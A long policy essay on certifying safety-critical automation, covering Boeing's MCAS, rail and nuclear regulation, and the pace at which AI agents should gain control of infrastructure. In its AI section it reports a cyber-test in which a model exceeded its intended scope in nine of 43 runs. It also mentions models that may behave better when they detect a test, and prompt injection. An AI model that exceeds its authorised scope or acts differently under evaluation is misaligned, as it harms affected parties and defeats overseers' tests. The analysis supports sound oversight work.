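The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

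On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

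### A promise about pilot training

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the House committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

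Boeing had early evidence that pilots might need the training. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test, and Boeing said it had not been required to. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

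The assumed reaction time also determined how reliable MCAS had to be. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, for which the usual limit is one in 100,000 flight hours, because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. If they could not, the failure would be catastrophic, and the limit would be one in a billion. A difference of a few seconds therefore made the limit 10,000 times looser. A hypothetical fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have about ten false activations a year under the looser limit. If one crew in ten failed to recover, the fleet would lose about one aircraft a year.

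In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at low speed as well, increasing how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version. The chief engineer, who had approved the redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

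### Checking on the regulator's behalf

The FAA lets some manufacturers check part of their own compliance. The employees who do this, called authorised representatives, act for the FAA, but the company pays them. Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency cannot employ a specialist in every component. A regulator assessing a neural network would probably depend on the applicant even more, because few agencies have much experience of building them.

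The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. One representative accepted the plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. Another representative agreed to leave an alert unrepaired until 2020. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

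Not all of these silences broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". The FAA's own engineers were also overruled by their managers, who sided with Boeing over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49 per cent of the employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

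Democratic staff wrote the committee's report without Republican staff, as CBS News noted, and it harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA. But its central facts come from Boeing's emails and test records, and Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the regulations allowed a manufacturer to withhold the most important test result.

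### What explainability did for MCAS

MCAS was ordinary automation. An engineer could have written its main rule in a few lines of code and traced every activation to a sensor reading. This simplicity helped people find the flaw. In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues dismissed the second warning, and it never reached the FAA.

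Explainability therefore makes faults easier to find, but it protects the public only if the reviewer knows the system exists, has the current version, and can refuse to approve it. Such a reviewer could have caught the problem without reading any code, by asking what the system could output and how long a pilot would have to correct each output. The worst output was a repeated push towards the ground, and Boeing already had evidence that a pilot who took ten seconds to respond might be too late.

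A company that hides failed tests does more damage if its product is a neural network than if it is a simple program, because a reviewer cannot find the weakness by reading the network. Applicants with non-explainable controllers should therefore have to disclose every failed test and every version change, whether or not they think the change matters.

### What changed after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA has to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and the law protects their right to speak to the agency directly. Boeing changed MCAS on the 737 MAX to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once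 each time the angle becomes too high. The FAA also required simulator training for the plane's pilots, which it hadn't done before.

Congress later made an exception to another part of the law. The FAA had excused the 737 MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without such a system after December 2022. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss that date, so Congress lifted the deadline for them but required other safety improvements in return.

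In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against its representatives, but that managers could still affect their pay and furlough ranking. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA responded by capping production and increasing its inspections. Because this was a manufacturing failure, it is weak evidence of whether the FAA now reviews designs better.

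The FAA also took over the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This makes it possible to test whether delegated checks are as thorough as the FAA's own. For example, the FAA's inspectors might find 30 faults in their weeks and Boeing's might find 12 in the same number of similar aircraft. If both groups were equally thorough, a gap that large in the FAA's favour would occur by chance less than once in 100 trials.

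### Waivers and overlooked violations

A regulator can also weaken a rule without changing it, by granting waivers. An industry-wide waiver, such as the FRA's for track inspections, can have nearly the same effect as a new rule, but the agency can grant it without the analysis of costs and benefits that a major rule normally needs. An expiry date on a waiver helps only if the company has to justify the waiver again with new evidence and the agency has enough staff to examine that evidence.

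Enforcement is harder for outsiders to follow. Bloomberg Government's *Rail Regulator Sides With Industry on Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FRA issued a rule clarifying that it may dismiss violations that are not a "practical safety issue". Two unions asked the agency to define when it would do so, but it left the decision to government lawyers, case by case.

Some discretion is sensible, since pursuing a form filed a day late wastes inspectors' time. But under the track waiver, a railroad must act on a serious defect at once. If it waits three hours and no train derails, a lawyer could decide that the delay had no practical effect, and other railroads might treat three hours as the limit. The FRA could prevent this by publishing each dismissal with its reasons, so others could see which requirements it no longer enforces.

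### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires the NRC to set deadlines for final decisions: 18 months for applications to build and operate new reactors, and one year for applications to keep existing reactors running. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the order caps the fees the NRC can recover for its reviewers' hours. It also calls for staff cuts, although licensing teams may grow, and requires the agency to weigh economic and national security benefits as well as safety.

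The order argues that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from remote risks while ignoring the harms of going without nuclear power, including pollution from the alternatives. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order adds that hourly fees reward the agency for slow reviews.

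The argument about alternatives is strong, because delaying a reactor may keep a coal plant running. The other two are weaker. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two, and the main obstacles were cost and weak demand. Congress sets the agency's budget, so longer reviews do not simply give it more money to spend. A cap gives the agency an incentive to shorten reviews. If a review needs 30,000 hours at $300 an hour but the cap covers only 20,000, the NRC has to find $3 million elsewhere or stop asking questions.

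Faster licensing has support in both parties. Kaufman reports in *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* that the Senate almost unanimously passed a 2024 law with similar aims. Caroline DeWitte, a co-founder of the reactor developer Oklo, told Kaufman that the old NRC made applicants assume that passive safety features could fail, even when those features depended on the physics of a metal. The NRC official who rejected Oklo's application in 2022 had called it one of the worst the agency had ever reviewed. Paul Dickman, a former chief of staff to an NRC chair, said he was confident that the staff would still make applicants prove their reactors safe.

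Critics of the order object more to political control than to speed. In June 2025 Trump fired NRC commissioner Chris Hanson, who said he was dismissed without cause. In NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Gardner reported for Reuters that two of the three remaining commissioners later told a Senate hearing they felt Trump could fire them if they obstructed faster approvals.

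In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the decision as also covering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* is more cautious. It notes that the Court addressed only one agency, but considers similar protections against removal at other agencies to be on "precarious legal footing".

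The order requires the NRC to decide within 18 months, not to approve, so it could lawfully refuse an applicant whose evidence was incomplete. But a commissioner who expects to lose her job for refusing may approve the application anyway. Suppose an applicant offers a learned controller's operating record as evidence and starts collecting it on the day it applies. Even 18 months without a failure at one plant would support only a claim of no more than one failure in about 4,400 hours, and the commissioner could not wait for more evidence. Applicants who need longer records should have to collect them before the 18 months begin.

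Former NRC officials also worry about what the public will be able to see. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff, whom it does not name. One participant said that the White House now reviews the commission's rules and may ask for changes, and that the public would not learn how the two resolved a disagreement. Another expected the commissioners' written votes to stay secret for 20 years or more. One speaker did not expect an immediate safety problem but thought that present decisions could cause trouble later. The discussion represents only one side.

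Three former NRC chairs made a similar case in Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*. They also argued, as quoted by the Exchange Monitor, that American reactor vendors would suffer if the NRC had to cut corners on safety, because foreign buyers rely on the NRC's reputation.

### When caution delays safer equipment

Supporters of faster reviews can point to the slow arrival of digital protection systems in American reactors. Duke Energy withdrew an earlier application to install one at its Oconee plant, applied again in 2008, and received NRC approval in 2010. Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a digital system at Diablo Canyon in October 2011 and waited until December 2016 for a decision. By then the company had announced plans to close the plant. Meanwhile, many plants kept analogue equipment that was getting harder to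 repair and, unlike digital equipment, could not test itself continuously.

The NRC had a sound reason to be careful. A protection system usually has several copies of each measuring channel so that one failure does not disable the system, but if every copy runs the same software, one programming error can disable them all. The agency therefore generally expected applicants to show that the plant could cope with such a failure, often by using a different kind of backup.

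The order of the work caused some of the delay, though. Reviewers wanted detailed evidence about the finished system, so an owner had to spend heavily on design and testing before knowing whether the NRC would accept the result. In 2018 the NRC offered a process that allows approval earlier in development. The Waterford plant in Louisiana used it for a digital upgrade and received approval in about 13 months. The upgrade covered only part of the protection system, so comparing it with Diablo Canyon exaggerates the improvement.

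A regulator can estimate whether more review would prevent more harm than the delay would cause. Suppose new equipment would cut a plant's chance of a serious accident from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Three more years of review would then add 3 in 100,000 to the total risk. Suppose also that the review has a 1 per cent chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise go unnoticed for ten years and raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year. On average, the review would reduce the total risk by about 10 in 100,000, which is more than the delay adds, so it should continue. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the review prevents less harm than the delay causes. The break-even point is about 0.3 per cent.

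Waiting for documents and repeating work on identical equipment almost never reveal a new flaw, so regulators should cut the review time spent on them first.

### Telling a faster review from a weaker one

A weaker review will not show up in accident records for many years. If all 94 large American reactors ran for a year without a serious accident, we could use the 3/n rule to exclude only a rate above about three such accidents a year across the fleet. Outsiders therefore have to judge the review by how the agency works.

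| What to check | Sign of a faster review | Sign of a weaker review |
|---|---|---|
| Where the saved time came from | Less waiting, and reuse of findings about identical equipment | Fewer specialist hours on new safety questions |
| What happens at the deadline | The agency refuses incomplete applications and keeps its staff | Reviewers expect punishment for refusing |
| Delegated checks | The agency sees raw results and repeats a sample | The agency sees summaries written by the company |
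| Disagreement | The agency publishes objections and answers them | Objections disappear from the record |
| Outcomes | Some applicants still have to change their designs | Nearly every design passes unchanged |

An executive order directed the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed when they tested a reactor. The NRC's final rule on reusing that evidence is stricter. It requires applicants to identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

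Independent criticism was still reaching the public in July 2026. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, supported the agency's broad overhaul of reactor rules in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that the speed and breadth of the work could produce contradictions. The committee found that draft guidance on worst-case doses did not make clear whether applicants had to consider a sudden rise in power without a shutdown, which in some microreactors could be much worse than a loss of cooling. A learned controller that turned the control drums too far could cause such an accident. The committee also found that a proposed software quality requirement would not cover some digital controls that matter to safety.

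In November the NRC narrowed the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The July letter already concentrated on novel and noteworthy matters, so the committee can still find important gaps with a narrower scope. An outsider should check whether the final rules close those gaps and whether the committee can still decide for itself what counts as novel.

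Review outcomes can show signs of possible pressure on reviewers within a few years. Suppose reviewers used to require a significant safety change in three applications out of ten. If that rate still held, the chance of the next ten all passing unchanged would be less than 3 per cent (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). Better applications might explain such a run, so someone outside the agency would need to examine a few of them in full. This is possible only if the agency publishes the changes it required as well as the approvals it granted.

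## Deciding how fast advanced AI should gain authority over infrastructure

The FAA and the NRC mostly review equipment with one stated job, such as moving a stabiliser or turning control drums. A general-purpose AI agent can draft a maintenance plan, search a company's records, rewrite control software or, if it has the password, change the heated tank's set point. Developers usually build such an agent on a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text. Power, water and chemical companies could save money by delegating all of these tasks to it. How quickly they should do so depends partly on how much of the experience with narrower controllers still applies.

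### Advice and control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where companies use AI in such plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment.

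The guidance sorts a company's systems into layers, from sensors and valves at the bottom, through local controllers and control rooms, to business networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers, where they detect faults or forecast maintenance. Some local controllers run small trained models, for example to balance loads. LLMs typically work at the top, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. This was the situation in December 2025. Agents have become much more capable since, so some companies may have gone further.

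Product names are a poor guide to what a system is. The trade press calls the coordinated controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant "AI agents", but Yokogawa trained them to control one process. They are learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, and they cannot decide to do something else. It is more useful to ask what the software can change:

| | Advice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Power grid** | Suggest which line to repair first | Open a circuit breaker |
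| **Water system** | Explain an odd chlorine reading | Change the chlorine dose |
| **Chemical plant** | Summarise the night's alarms | Raise the tank's set point |

Writing control software falls between giving advice and exercising control. Suppose an agent rewrites the few lines of code that run a heated tank, and an engineer glances at them and loads them. Formally, the agent only gave advice, but its code may move the tank's valve for the next ten years. A regulator should therefore treat the agent as controlling the equipment, unless somebody tests its code as thoroughly as they would test a human programmer's.

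*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how soon that happens. The harm a single answer could do will therefore change with use, so a check at launch that finds little potential for harm may not hold later. The same drift occurred in the control room where an operator stopped checking most of the software's suggestions, and an agent that writes fluent reasons for its advice may speed it up.

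CISA reported in its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), that it had responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used LLM-driven tools, including at critical infrastructure organisations. The tools rely on familiar techniques but let intruders work faster and attack more targets. A company that gives an agent the power to open breakers also has to consider what an intruder could do with that agent.

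### Voluntary guidance and delayed law

CISA's guidance advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false answers. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Like the nuclear regulators, the agencies want owners to consider whether established technology would be sufficient.

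The most useful recommendation is that the plant should send data out to the AI system, but the system should have no standing connection back into the plant. At the heated tank, the agent would receive a copy of the temperature record but could not operate the valve, whatever it decided to do.

The recommendation to keep a human in the loop is weaker, for reasons the agencies partly acknowledge. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose manual skills, and that problems with an AI system in active control can escalate before anyone notices. But they set no minimum for how often an operator must catch a bad suggestion, or for how much time she must have to catch it.

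The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight among the legal duties that will apply to high-risk systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, explains that an amending law, in force by late July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. DLA Piper, another law firm, confirms that the new date covers critical infrastructure.

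The Act's list leaves out chemical production, so it would not cover the heated tank. It probably would not cover an agent that only schedules a water company's repair crews either. Systems on the market before the duties start in December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to install agents before then. Replacing the underlying model should count as a significant change, for the same reasons that retraining is more than a minor change to an aircraft.

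### No fixed job and no stated domain

Engineers could judge the mine reactor's controller by its worst command because it could only turn drums. An engineer can similarly list what an agent's account allows, even though nobody can list everything the agent might do. If the account can only read temperatures and move one set point between 75 and 82 °C, the agent can do nothing else to the tank, however capable the model is. An agent with an administrator's password could affect everything on the network.

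A recent incident shows why the list should depend on access rather than instructions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

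That 21 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would stray while running a water plant, because the task was to break into a network and the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release. They had also deliberately left the internet connected, which was standard practice for them at the time but no longer is. Disconnecting it would have kept the model inside the simulated network more reliably than any instruction.

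The operational domain is just as hard to define. The runway finder's developer could divide its domain into cells and count the pictures in each. But an agent reads maintenance notes, emails and suppliers' manuals, and nobody can divide all possible text into cells. Some of that text may also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document and the model follows as if its owner had written them. An owner can reduce this risk by letting the agent read only numbers from the plant's own instruments, but that removes much of the reason for using an LLM.

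Even a frozen LLM may be less predictable than the tank's frozen network. CISA's guidance notes that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same question can get different answers. An agent may fail a test it passed before, so the tester would have to repeat the test to learn how often the agent fails.

### A new model every four months

Agents could collect operating experience much faster than a single distillation column can. Suppose 1,000 water plants use the same agent, its maker replaces the underlying model every four months, and no plant has a serious failure during that time. By the 3/n rule for failure-free running:

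1,000 sites × 2,920 hours = 2.92 million hours

2.92 million / 3 = at most one failure per 973,000 hours

8.76 million hours a year across all sites / 973,000 = 9 failures a year

At this rate, one plant would have a failure every 111 years, which its owner might accept, but the country would have nine a year. Nine a year is tolerable if each failure stops a pump for ten minutes, but not if it makes drinking water unsafe.

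Adding more plants would not lower the figure of nine failures a year. With 10,000 plants, four months without a failure would support a limit on each plant's failure rate that was ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many plants, so the total would be the same. The figure depends only on how long each model stays in service. A year without a failure would lower it to three a year, and three years would lower it to one.

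The old model's record provides some evidence about a new one, since the maker probably trained both in much the same way. But if one replacement in 20 introduces a serious flaw, three replacements a year will introduce one about every seven years. The owner could keep each model for longer, although attackers would have more time to study it and its maker might stop supporting it. Or the owner could run the new model beside the old one for four months, giving it the same data but no authority. The owner would still collect 2.92 million hours of decisions, and the new model's mistakes would harm nobody. The owner would learn what the new model proposed, but not how the plant would have responded.

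Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. A model that behaved better whenever it detected a test would break the rule's assumption that the trial resembles later service.

### One flaw at every site

The calculation also assumes that the plants fail separately, but a particular date, a faulty update or the same malicious message could trigger one flaw at all 1,000 plants. For such a failure, the fleet's four months without an incident count as four months of evidence rather than 2.92 million hours, because the plants would all have failed together or not at all. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of nine such events a year, each affecting 1,000 plants.

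Protection systems at each site may not be enough. Suppose each of 1,000 agents runs a 20 MW battery or generator, and a separate trip disconnects the equipment if the agent behaves dangerously. Disconnecting one site is safe, because losing 20 MW barely affects the grid. But if all 1,000 trips work as designed at the same moment, the grid loses 20,000 MW. A grid with 3,000 MW of quickly available reserve would have to cut off customers, and might collapse.

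A grid operator could prevent this by capping the number of sites one model controls. If the reserve is 3,000 MW, no single model should control more than 150 of these sites, or fewer if the grid needs part of that reserve for other failures. Using models from different makers at the remaining sites would help, though models trained on much the same text may share errors, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A regulator that licenses one site at a time could approve all 1,000 without checking how many use the same model.

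### Whether anyone can judge the evidence

The NRC can check a calculation of how fast graphite heats up. A regulator assessing an advanced AI agent would also want to know whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and users do not want. A misaligned agent might behave well in every trial and then badly once it had more authority, so a clean operating record would be weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a valve.

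Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

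METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, an argument that gets weaker with each better model. Most industrial equipment becomes easier to trust with experience, but a company that deploys a more capable agent every four months can rely on METR's argument less each time. METR's review was also about catastrophic harm in general, not about agents in water plants, where a less capable model could still do damage through an ordinary mistake.

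The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so a regulator working only from public documents would have been too optimistic about it.

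METR had much more non-public data for its later review of the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer may therefore disagree about whether a model has passed a limit the company defined, even when the reviewer has good access.

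The underlying difficulty is that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. With ordinary software, regulators can at least trace the code to its requirements.

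American agencies have begun to prepare for AI failures. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports ten voluntary practices from CISA and two other agencies for detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents involving rogue agents. But CISA may have less specialised knowledge to offer individual industries. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, quotes its acting chief as wanting people who "can pivot from day to day". Generalists are useful when attackers move from water companies to hospitals in a week, but it takes a power grid specialist to ask what would happen if 1,000 batteries disconnected at once.

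### Competition and human control

Even if every agent passed its own review, people might still lose control of infrastructure through a series of individually reasonable decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through small steps, each of which saves time or money. For example, a utility with 20 operators who can run its plant by hand might cut two a year, with a sound safety case each time. After eight years it would have four, too few to staff even one manual-control position day and night.

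*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to society as a whole. According to the paper, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human workers, who can strike, quit or refuse. If AI does the work, people lose that influence. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't, and the winners use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse. The paper argues that humans could permanently lose influence without any AI system deliberately seizing power.

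The competitive part of this argument fits the industries described so far, particularly small reactors, where each staff post adds most to the cost of power. However, many utilities are local monopolies. A water company that keeps its operators will not lose customers to one that dismisses them, so the pressure to automate comes from owners and from regulators who want lower bills. Governments therefore have more control over the pace of automation in water supply than in, say, freight.

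*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than no humans holding it. The paper argues that humans would still own the companies and could tax the income AI produced. Handing decisions to an aligned AI might also be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. And since the change would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared, with AI's help.

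These are good objections to a forecast that all of humanity will lose power, but they help a regulator less. She cannot grant an agent authority on the basis that it is aligned if nobody can yet establish that it is. Responding later also requires people who can still do the work. American railroads struggled to rehire after their cuts, and a city cannot go without water for months while its utility rehires.

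Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance, since they contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Disputes over automation in transport support this objection. Track workers sued over inspection waivers, pilots' unions opposed single-pilot flight, and an appeals court upheld the two-person crew rule. Resistance doesn't always succeed, and the railroads eventually got a track waiver. It is also strongest while the workers are still there, so an agent that takes over a post nobody has filled for years will face less of it.

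### The cost of waiting

Regulators can also harm people by delaying a machine that is safer than human operators. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports a calculation by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is right, a delay that left 100 million of those miles to human drivers would have led to about 310 more injury crashes.

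An independent study supports the direction of that result. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo could gather statistical evidence of its safety because car crashes are common. Fatal crashes are rarer. Under the 3/n rule, even 271 million miles without one would support only the claim that the rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. Accidents at dams or chemical plants are much rarer still, so an AI agent could run one of these sites for decades without producing comparable evidence. Waymo's software also performs a single task, operates in specified areas and can usually stop the car.

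The areas where an autonomous system operates can shrink as well as grow. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets. A water company could not pull back so easily if it had already dismissed its operators.

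Labour shortages can strengthen the case for giving AI authority sooner. If a small town cannot find anyone to work the night shift at its water plant, the control room may be empty without an AI agent. Even a fairly unreliable agent can then be an improvement, as with Garmin's emergency landing system. The town should have to show that it offered reasonable pay, and the agent's authority should end when the operator arrives in the morning.

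Cyberattacks are another reason to give AI authority sooner. If an intruder's tools can spread through a network in two minutes and an engineer needs ten to approve a response, the defensive system has to act without her approval. Cutting off remote connections to the plant is a good candidate for automatic action, because the local controllers keep running and staff can restore the connections later.

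AI agents can provide much of their benefit without authority over equipment. Suppose a power company has a million customers, each without power for two hours a year, and an agent's repair planning would cut that time by a tenth. At $10 per customer-hour, each year of delay in using the agent costs $2 million. The agent can provide this entire saving by advising a dispatcher, who has time to read a repair plan. A company that asks to give an agent control should therefore count only the benefits beyond those of such advice.

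### Three ways to set the pace

Regulators could tie an agent's authority to its operating record, to whether people can undo its actions, or to the equipment that would stop it:

| Authority depends on | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of failure-free exposure | Easy to measure | The count restarts with each model and reveals little about shared flaws |
| Reversibility: whether someone can undo an action before it does harm | Applies to a new model with no record | Small actions can add up, and somebody must be able to undo them |
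| Independent protection | Still works after the model changes | Needs a measurable limit and a safe state |

Records of public use already influence judgements about AI. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic model, METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence about common failures. But a rule that granted authority over infrastructure on this basis would favour the makers with the most customers and tempt makers to classify failures as something else.

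Reversibility is a better guide to which powers an agent should get first. Anthropic also separates reversible from irreversible threats in its risk assessment. At a water plant, starting a spare pump is easy to undo, but switching the town to a different water source may not be. After Flint, Michigan, switched in 2014, more corrosive water damaged its pipes and released lead into the supply. Some actions are reversible only if someone acts quickly. If a wrong chlorine dose takes two hours to reach the first house, and staff need 30 minutes to notice it and 15 to divert the water, they can undo the mistake, but not if it happens at night when nobody is on site.

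Protective equipment independent of the agent should set the outer limit on what the agent can do. The plant's owner could fit a dosing pump too small to raise chlorine above 4 milligrams per litre, the American limit for drinking water. The agent could still add too little, so a separate analyser, with settings the agent cannot change, would have to close the outlet when the level fell too low. A storage tank would then supply the town for the next twelve hours. Like the mine reactor's slow motors, this equipment still works when the model changes, so it is the most suitable basis for approving an agent that nobody fully understands.

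The three rules work best together. Suppose the agent may change only the chlorine dose, the protection fails once in 100 demands, and the agent starts at ten plants. After four months without a demand on the protection, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of nine demands a year across the ten plants, or one harmful event in about 11 years. If the owner doubles the number of plants, the limit rises to one harmful event every five to six years until there is new evidence. If the owner goes straight from ten plants to 1,000, it rises to nine harmful events a year.

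Exposure should therefore limit how fast the fleet grows. Going from ten plants to 1,000 by doubling every four months takes seven steps, or 28 months, and the same model has to stay in service throughout. A company that replaces its model every four months would never get past the first doubling unless it could show that each new version was at least as safe as the last. Without that evidence, it would have to choose between using the newest model and giving an older one wider authority. The cap for shared flaws would still apply, so the fleet could not exceed 150 plants if that were the most the region could close and still supply safe water.
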